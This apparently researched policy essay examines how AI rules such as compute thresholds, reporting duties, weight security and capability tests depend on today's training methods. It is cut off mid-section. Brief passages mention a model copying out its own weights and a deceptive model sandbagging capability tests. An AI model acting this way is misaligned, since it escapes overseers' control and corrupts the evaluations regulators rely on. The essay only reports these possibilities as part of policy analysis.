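# Which AI regulations depend on features of today's technical paradigm

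## What AI rules assume about the technology they govern

Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have drawn up rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many of these rules define what they cover in terms that describe how companies build AI today, such as a number of arithmetic operations, a training run, a file of model weights or a training dataset. A rule that uses these terms works only while certain facts about the technology hold. These facts are the rule's technical assumptions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI in use, finds similar assumptions behind current rules on computing power: that a model gains its abilities during a long and costly computation in a small number of places, and that the party to regulate is the developer who owns or rents the machines.

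### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Today's frontier models are large neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight, or parameter. These weights are set by a training algorithm rather than chosen by a programmer. The algorithm measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

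*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with the advice of more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather data, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. In pretraining, the model learns to predict this data, for example the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards good answers.

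In practice, developers don't always follow this sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes how the Chinese company trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then merged the experts into one model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others.

Training produces a file of weights. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or publish it for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Inference is the use of that file to answer a question or carry out a task. It takes computation but doesn't change the weights. How a model performs depends partly on inference. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps take more computation. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from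 computation during inference, though larger pretraining runs continue to help.

### What a FLOP count measures

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. People often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, according to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*. At full speed, ten thousand of these chips would therefore need about a year to perform 10^26 operations. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 per cent of full speed, according to *Estimation*, the methods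 page of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models.

For language models there is a short approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (Researchers often write N for the number of parameters and call the formula 6ND.) The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or 4.

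DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a good worked example, because its developer published the inputs. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, however, and sends each token through only a fraction of the network, about 49 billion parameters. Epoch AI advises counting only the active part in such cases. Pretraining used 33 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

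Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, about 33 times the correct figure. The correct figure excludes post-training. If post-training added just over 3 per cent, the total would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use this formula for some models, or multiply the number of chips by running time, top speed and average utilisation. The Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, which seems achievable for a developer with full records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Outsiders' estimates can be much less accurate. Epoch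 AI gives its most speculative figures, including its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, an error range of a factor of about 31 in either direction. An error that large can easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

### Four kinds of rule

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a legal duty or presumption applies. It is meant to single out the few models that deserve close attention and leave everyone else alone. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a developer can calculate the amount before training starts. Compute also costs money, so universities and small firms mostly stay below the threshold. They do not want the threshold to determine which safeguards a model needs, because tests of the model are better suited to that. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an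 industry body, also treats compute as a stand-in for capability until better measures mature.

Training-run reporting requires developers to tell a government about a large training run before, during or after it. This is meant to give officials time to prepare tests or defences before a new capability spreads. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers above a compute threshold to disclose planned training runs, safety test results and their measures to protect model weights. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice three to four weeks before training begins, but they accept that it would be of limited use for judging risk because there would be no trained model to examine.

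Weight security rules require developers to protect the file that holds a model's weights. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, but a thief who copies the weights gets it for almost nothing. The thief can also run the model where the developer cannot monitor it or cut off access. The AI Act therefore requires cybersecurity for the most capable models, and the European Commission counts the theft of weights as a serious incident that developers must report, including cases where a model copies its own weights out.

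Data provenance rules require developers to record or disclose the sources and contents of their training data. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's note, the EU requires providers to publish summaries of their training data and comply with copyright law. Such records let authors check whether a developer used a particular body of work, and let regulators look for personal or dangerous material. In the EU these duties also apply to general-purpose models well below the frontier, so they depend less on compute than the other three kinds of rules do.

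### A method for comparing them

Every rule has a trigger that determines whom or what it covers, an object it acts on (such as a model, a training run, a file or a dataset), and a means of enforcement, by which a regulator learns of a breach and responds. Each part has its own technical assumptions, which should be listed separately because a rule with a sound trigger can still fail for lack of enforcement.

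The next step is to suppose that one assumption is false and work out the result. There are four possible outcomes:

- the rule misses dangerous systems;
- the rule covers harmless ones;
- nobody can enforce the rule;
- the rule is unaffected.

Take an invented rule: anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report it.

The trigger of 10^26 training operations assumes that a dangerous model needs more training than that. Ansari describes how this assumption could fail. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try many times at inference. These figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is real, and the rule would not cover such a system. The trigger also assumes that models above the line are worth a report. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025,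 as the first model in its data above 10^26, and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If most of those turn out to be ordinary products, officials will have to read reports on harmless systems.

The rules apply to "a model" that someone "trains". This wording assumes that each model is separate, has one developer, and at some point finishes training. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has done that much training itself, so on a literal reading neither must report. Drafters can fix this by counting cumulative compute, as the EU does, but they must then specify what counts towards the total. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data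 the developer discards, but excludes the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. A developer could therefore train a model with a very large amount of compute, distil it into one that takes less, and count only the compute for the second.

Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes it unclear what counts as a single training run, and that it is also unclear when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer that never stops training has no obvious reporting date, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a report is late.

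Enforcement depends on a training run of this size being hard to hide. The options that Erben and colleagues discuss all rely on this in some way. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, regulators could keep a register of big computing clusters, and analysts could look for models that perform too well for their declared compute. If developers learned to spread training across many small sites, the first two checks would lose most of their value. The third would remain, but it requires a stable relation between compute and performance, as the trigger itself does. If all three checks failed, developers would still have a duty to report, but compliance would in effect be voluntary.

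Some technical changes would not affect the invented rule. It would still apply if chipmakers moved from floating-point to integer arithmetic, for example, because it refers to "operations". The AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations, so it would need an amendment or a broad interpretation. Heim and Koessler use the broader term "operations" for this reason.

### Gradual erosion and a change of paradigm

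Assumptions can fail gradually or suddenly, and the two kinds of failure need different remedies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats algorithmic progress, which steadily lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, as the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a new base model that performs on a par with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's but activates at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If both were trained on the same amount of data, the 6ND formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens) would put the new model's training compute at a third of V4-Pro's or less.

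Regulators can correct this gradual erosion by setting a new threshold, but they have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain capability must fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch only the leading models of the day must rise as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues add that limited staff at the regulator and society's growing ability to cope with a capability are also reasons to raise it.

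A change of paradigm breaks the link between what a rule measures and what it is meant to control. One can test for this by ranking the models of one period by training compute and again by capability. Under gradual erosion, the two rankings still roughly agree, and the only question is where to set the compute threshold. When the rankings stop agreeing, no threshold will work. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a small-scale example. It was the company's newer flagship, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, which would make it a warning and not yet a change of paradigm.

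Ansari goes further and says that "training compute determines capability" is already false at the frontier. That is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But training compute can still be informative about capability, and the finding by Bengio and colleagues that larger pretraining runs still improve models is evidence that it is.

A rule's assumptions about what it regulates can also stop being true. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, as a future paradigm to explore. If that became normal, a training run would have no end and the weights would have no final version. Raising or lowering the 10^26 compute threshold would not solve this problem, because a regulator still could not say which day's version of the model it applied to.

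The same technical change can affect the four kinds of rule differently. Longer inference weakens a compute threshold but leaves the case for weight security intact, since nobody can run the model without the weights. Distillation lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute, though lowering the threshold may partly offset this. It also lets outsiders copy some of a model's ability from its answers, which securing the weights does not prevent.

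## The case for relying on compute while it still marks the most capable models

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of what critics say about training compute. Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk, but defend it because a regulator needs some way to choose which models to examine closely, and they think the alternatives do this worse.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through three correlations. As training compute rises, a model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls in a regular way that researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to come with greater ability on practical tasks. Greater ability tends to bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more things and more people rely on it. None of these correlations is perfect. Some abilities appear suddenly, and risk also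 depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. The errors add up across the three correlations, so a regulator cannot determine from a compute figure which safeguards a model needs.

Training compute is a practical way for regulators to decide which models to examine. Developers know the figure before training starts, so duties such as tighter security can apply during training. A cloud company can check the figure from its usage records without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer who uses less compute to evade the rules, but keeps the same methods, also gets a weaker model.

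Capability tests lack most of these advantages. They require a trained model, take a lot of work, and rarely prove that an ability is absent. A developer could also train a model to score badly on a known test while keeping the ability, and a deceptive model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler also reject "effective compute", a figure adjusted for better training methods, as a basis for regulation. Calculating it requires choosing a measure of performance, and regulators lack the data and access to models needed.

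Supporters of compute thresholds therefore recommend starting with compute, which is easy to measure, and using more demanding measures second. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead only to notification, testing and perhaps some precautions. Regulators in other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in depth only if it does. The EU AI Act also allows for corrections. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations may show that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

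### Small developers and the courts

Supporters also argue that a threshold protects small companies. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He questioned whether regulators should look at compute at all instead of a system's actual risks. A month later, the AI news site Transformer responded in an opinion piece, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argues that without a threshold, someone would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities, which only the largest companies could afford, and that most of the tests would examine models that obviously pose no such danger.

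How well a threshold protects small companies depends on the price of computation. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented chips, and 10^25 about $7 million. They also report that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $10 million by about 2030, and a fixed threshold would start to cover companies of modest size.

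California's legislators anticipated this. The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test already required more compute than the operations test, and it would have required still more as chips got cheaper. A cost test keeps small firms out, but it also exempts a dangerous model once it becomes cheap enough to train.

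Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter argue in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that compute could matter in court even where no statute mentions it. Liability for negligence depends partly on whether the developer could foresee the harm. Because scaling laws link compute to capability, a court might find it foreseeable that someone would misuse or steal a model that took an enormous amount of compute to train. Compute might also help a court decide how much security a company owed after it made public promises about safety. Like thresholds, these uses assume that more compute means a more capable model. If small training runs begin to produce dangerous models, a developer could cite its low compute as a defence.

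Pistillo and colleagues expect any threshold to need changes, perhaps quickly. Congress could let an agency issue a new threshold before taking public comments. It could also set a fixed interval for review, since US agencies are more likely to review a rule when they have a clear deadline. They add that Congress must grant such powers explicitly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

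### What has to be true for the filter to work

A filter can make two kinds of mistake, and one is more serious than the other. If a harmless model lands above the threshold, its developer pays for some tests and the model passes, but if a dangerous model lands below, probably nobody tests it at all. The defence that compute is "only a first filter" addresses the complaint about harmless models but not the one about dangerous models.

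A regulator could lower the threshold to leave a margin of safety, but the number of models it covers grows quickly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models had exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by 2024.

The case therefore depends on the prediction that the first model with a new dangerous ability will be among those trained with the most compute. Transformer acknowledges this. Its argument covers abilities that no model yet has, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and sets aside what to do when those abilities spread to smaller models.

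The shift towards post-training and inference since early 2025 has weakened some of the support for that prediction. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total and, with one small exception, at most about 14 per cent. They doubted that post-training would let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they expected any break in the link between compute and risk to be gradual. But Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued the same year that this link was changing too fast for fixed thresholds.

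Transformer suggests that regulators could repair the compute threshold by counting computation used in reinforcement learning or even inference, or by adding other triggers, such as money spent or capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". Someone would have to test smaller models to find out whether the capability trigger applies, and the threshold was meant to avoid those tests.

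A compute threshold can identify the right models for closer testing and still achieve little if the tests miss the danger. Heim and Koessler described testing for dangerous capabilities as a young field in which researchers disagreed about methods.

Even a filter that works perfectly gives officials only limited warning time. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, other developers could reach the same ability with 10^25 operations after about two years. If the factor is 60, they could do so after about seven months. Both rates come from the range of published estimates in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A regulator who wants early warning can use this time to prepare defences, but a government that wants to keep the ability out of everyone's hands must act before the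 time runs out.

### The argument that the lever expires

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. In his paper, he asks how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. He assumes a regime like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which he helped draft. Under that proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

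The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It allows clusters larger than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but people could keep using existing models.

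Barnett's argument about such a regime runs as follows:

1. A training threshold works only if models below it are safe and models above it need a large cluster of chips that inspectors can monitor.
2. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, so governments must keep lowering the threshold.
3. As the threshold falls, smaller clusters become large enough to break the rule, and inspectors have to find and monitor many more sites.
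4. Developers also learn to spread one training run across several sites, so they can combine clusters that are each too small to attract monitoring.
5. If one consumer graphics card is eventually enough to train a dangerous model, control through compute probably becomes infeasible.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked.

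The sixteen-chip limit shows how quickly this could happen. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in a common training format. At 40 per cent of that speed, sixteen of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years of threefold annual progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over two months. If progress were sixtyfold a year, they could do it in a month after only one year. Sixteen chips can already pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in under three weeks, so the limit does much less to enforce monitoring than to enforce the ban.

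A single failure could be permanent. A frontier model takes many thousands of chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants to prevent the training of such a model, since controlling its use afterwards would be far harder. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. He advises governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

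Heim and Koessler accept that better methods will keep reducing the compute needed, but they treat the rate of that reduction as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may have to fall, because society can adapt. For example, if companies use AI to repair their software, a model that could once break into it becomes less dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that defences may arrive too late, and that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them. Heim and Koessler's position seems reasonable for harms that society can absorb while it adapts. It is much weaker where one successful attack would be catastrophic, which is the only case MIRI's proposal is built for.

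The speed of the decline matters as much as its direction. With threefold progress, a regime like this would work for several years, but with sixtyfold progress it could fail before negotiators finished the treaty.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues think lowering the threshold each year would not be enough, so they also propose restrictions on research. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. First, steady progress would allow dangerous training on ever smaller clusters. Second, a single invention could reduce the compute needed by as much as years of steady progress would. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2. Third, a new approach to AI might need very little compute from the start. A falling threshold could not keep up with a sudden jump, because regulators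 would learn of the new method only after someone had it.

The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on distributed training. They would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars. That boundary is hard to draw. For example, the smaller active network in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is an ordinary way to cut running costs, but it also reduces the compute needed for training, which the restrictions are meant to prevent. A law would have to either ban much of commercial engineering or try to judge what a method is for, even though anyone who learns the method can use it for something else.

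Scher and colleagues' enforcement plan depends on how few people have the necessary skills. They estimate the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. In training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, inspectors would also check that developers used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

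The approved list looks like the most workable part, since checking a program against a list is easier than judging a researcher's intentions. But it applies only to runs that inspectors know about. Runs below 10^22 operations need no approval, and researchers commonly test new methods on small models before scaling them up. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that governments might refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. Tracking human researchers also achieves much less if AI systems can do the research themselves, and Barnett warns that AI companies are racing to reach that point.

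Imperfect limits on research could still slow progress. If they cut annual progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a decline in the compute needed that would have taken three years would take about eight. This seems plausible for research that companies would otherwise publish, but much less so for a secret state programme. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents. Those have an additional safeguard, because making a weapon requires physical materials as well as knowledge, just as AI requires chips.

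### Chips, data centres and inspectors

A compute threshold depends on accurate figures, which at present come from developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify them. This may be acceptable for a filter aimed at large companies. Transformer argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, given a good chance of getting caught. But that argument holds only while training is expensive and the developer is a company within reach of the law, so it does not apply to a rival state.

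Some independent checks are possible today, according to the hardware review, though each has gaps:

- Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what the customer did with another provider or with its own machines.
- Electricity meters reveal large computing sites, but cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.
- Inspectors can visit a data centre, but the work is labour-intensive and they cannot watch continuously.
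- Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work.

More reliable tools are still at the research stage. They include meters built into chips to count operations, and cryptographic records that prove how a developer trained a model. The review cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Even on the shortest schedule, threefold annual progress would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 400 before the mechanisms were in wide use. Perhaps for this reason, Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

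All of this depends on two physical facts. The first is that very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan dominates the most advanced production, where its only competitors are Samsung and Intel, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the more advanced end of the market. This makes a register of new chips feasible, and export controls rely on the same bottleneck. Barnett calls the concentration a "governance asset" and expects it to last for some time, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry and experts disagree about how far behind it is.

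Having few chip makers, however, helps regulators only with chips that have not yet been sold. How many sold chips can go unsupervised depends on the regime's compute threshold. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, but only about 290, costing some $9 million in 2025 prices, to perform 10^24. A register that lost track of a few hundred chips could therefore still support a reporting rule at 10^26, but not MIRI's ban at 10^24.

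Frontier training also takes place in large data centres that are hard to hide. This too holds less well at lower thresholds. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train and drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a large office building. A run of 10^26 operations with the same chips and schedule would draw about 26 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. Distributed training further weakens the assumption that training needs a large data centre. Start-ups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, although it remains unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

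Barnett recommends that governments encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and require new chips to report their location. Both measures would help keep hardware where inspectors can find it, but neither would address the few hundred older chips that are enough for a run of 10^24 operations.

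## The case for regulating companies or capabilities instead of training compute

A compute threshold fails as a filter if the most capable models fall below it, and by late 2026 this had begun to happen. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took far less. They included models that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, as the Chinese AI news site Jiqizhixin noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

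Critics of compute thresholds have expected problems with them since 2024, but they disagree about what should replace them. Some would regulate companies based on their spending or size, while others would regulate models based on what they can do.

### Compute as a cost

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, no model in use had reached the training threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order, so the rule rested on a belief about what future models would do. Hooker thought policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale. Developers have since passed 10^26, but they still can't predict new abilities much more precisely.

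Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since worked at the White House science office and OpenAI, raised a different objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 post on the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Compute is a cost, so AI developers want the same results from less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to economise. Ball compared compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law that regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow, though, so they have a reason to cross its thresholds.

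Ball's examples included a model from Cohere that came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. The Japanese company Sakana AI had also found a way to merge existing open models into a better one with very little new computation.

Companies probably have a much stronger incentive to save money on compute than to avoid regulation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, halving the compute would save $35 million. Escaping a duty to notify a regulator and run some tests would save far less. Deliberate evasion should therefore be a minor problem while the duties stay light, but companies will still keep finding ways to use less compute because it saves them money.

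Ball saw two options for a regulator and disliked both. If it kept raising the threshold to follow the frontier, the rule would cover only the largest firms, while smaller ones soon reached the same abilities with less compute. If it left the threshold at 10^26, cheaper chips would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a fixed threshold could also miss some leading models.

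Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe an early case of this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used less training compute than the bill's threshold.

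Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a legal definition of training compute would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so should the repeated work count twice? Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a second model with that design and stays below the threshold. Should the law cover the second model too? They think such questions can be answered in too many ways. US states could choose different answers, so the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

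### Rules triggered by the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide who must comply based on features of the company. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on models intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so a bank would not be covered for developing fraud-detection software.

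The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or require a company to meet two tests. They could also keep a compute threshold but apply its duties to the whole company, so that training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the threshold's weaknesses.

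Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company mainly because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does next, so US law regulates drugs one by one. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight through a failure in its own processes, so much of financial regulation applies to the whole bank. Similarly, an AI developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, and neither danger is a property of a particular model. Models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons can get it from a weaker model.

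A company rule also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the proposal, a covered developer might have to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially. The regular reports would still work if models never stopped learning, because they would be due on set dates rather than at the end of a training run.

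Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. A light version would require only disclosure. A stricter one might require written procedures for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would require licences and continuous inspections like those for nuclear power plants.

A company might try to evade the rule by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as they do in banking and labour law. An attempt would also be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier.

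Ball and Ramakrishnan take the objection that the rule would miss small but capable firms more seriously. At 2024 prices, $1 billion would have paid for about fourteen training runs of 10^26 operations. A company could therefore train one such model, pay for staff and experiments, and still spend well under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating companies would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They have no good answer for that case beyond strengthening society's defences, although they think the leading developers would still need rules of their own.

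The rule could also cover a large company whose models are harmless, such as one that spends $1 billion on a general-purpose model that turns out to be mediocre. Complying would cost that company little if the law required only disclosure, but it would be expensive under nuclear-style licensing. The $1 billion trigger therefore suits light duties better than heavy ones.

Ball's argument about costs also applies to this proposal, since companies would like to cut research spending. But so far, leading developers seem to spend their savings on more research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, believes a developer could stay at the frontier without ever doing a training run of more than 10^26 operations. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.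 If he is right, a company's total spending is still a good sign of frontier work, even when the size of its largest training run no longer is.

The trigger still depends on the technical assumption that being the first to reach the frontier requires a large and expensive organisation. A company that copies a published method or distils a leader's model avoids much of that expense. A trigger based on revenue would address Ball's point about costs, since companies want more revenue, but it would not cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell.

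Ball also seems to have changed his mind about the value of regulating only the biggest firms. In 2024 he doubted that this would achieve much, because those firms already tested their models seriously. The 2025 paper instead presents such rules as a way to help the public and the government learn about risks that nobody yet understands well.

### Duties that need few technical assumptions

Some duties would make sense however companies built their models. A developer's duty to report serious incidents begins when something goes wrong, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Whistleblower protection concerns the relationship between an employer and an employee. A duty to admit outside assessors gives them access to whatever the company is building at the time.

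SB 53 relies partly on duties of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach, in which companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims. The purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also recommends transparency as a form of oversight that can work across technical approaches.

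These duties still need a rule for deciding which companies they cover. The Carnegie report lists that choice among the decisions California faces as it puts the law into practice, while the state also reviews its definitions. The same problem would arise if the industry regulated itself. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI that the US executive branch is considering. The organisation's rules would legally bind all frontier developers, so someone would have to decide which developers count as frontier developers.

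The duties also rest on a few assumptions. Incident reporting works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to a model, which is difficult when strangers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Whistleblower protection depends on people seeing what goes on inside the company. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer employees will be able to notice misconduct. Outside assessors depend less on particular training methods, but they need some way to measure what they find.

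### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold covers a model based on what it can do in tests. The EU AI Act already contains a version of this idea. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, not by a fixed number. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal standards centre develop a definition that changes over time and focuses on the abilities relevant to each risk.

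A rule based on capabilities is attractive because it applies however a model gained an ability. If a law covers any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, it applies equally to a model that learned this in pretraining, through reinforcement learning or by some method nobody has invented yet. Algorithmic progress does not make the threshold out of date either. More developers cross it as training gets cheaper, but a regulator worried about the ability itself would want the law to cover them.

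Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless advise caution about capability triggers. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and some of those properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A capability trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new legal duties. The public currently relies on those developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

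Whether a model passes a test may also depend on how much computation the tester uses at inference, for longer reasoning or for many copies working together. A legal threshold would have to specify that amount and the tools the model may use, and a criminal or a foreign government could later use more computation.

These difficulties explain the appeal of a general metric that developers can measure early and cheaply. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a metric that developers already use.

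### How loss and perplexity work

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For n tokens, with p as the probability the model gave to each correct token:

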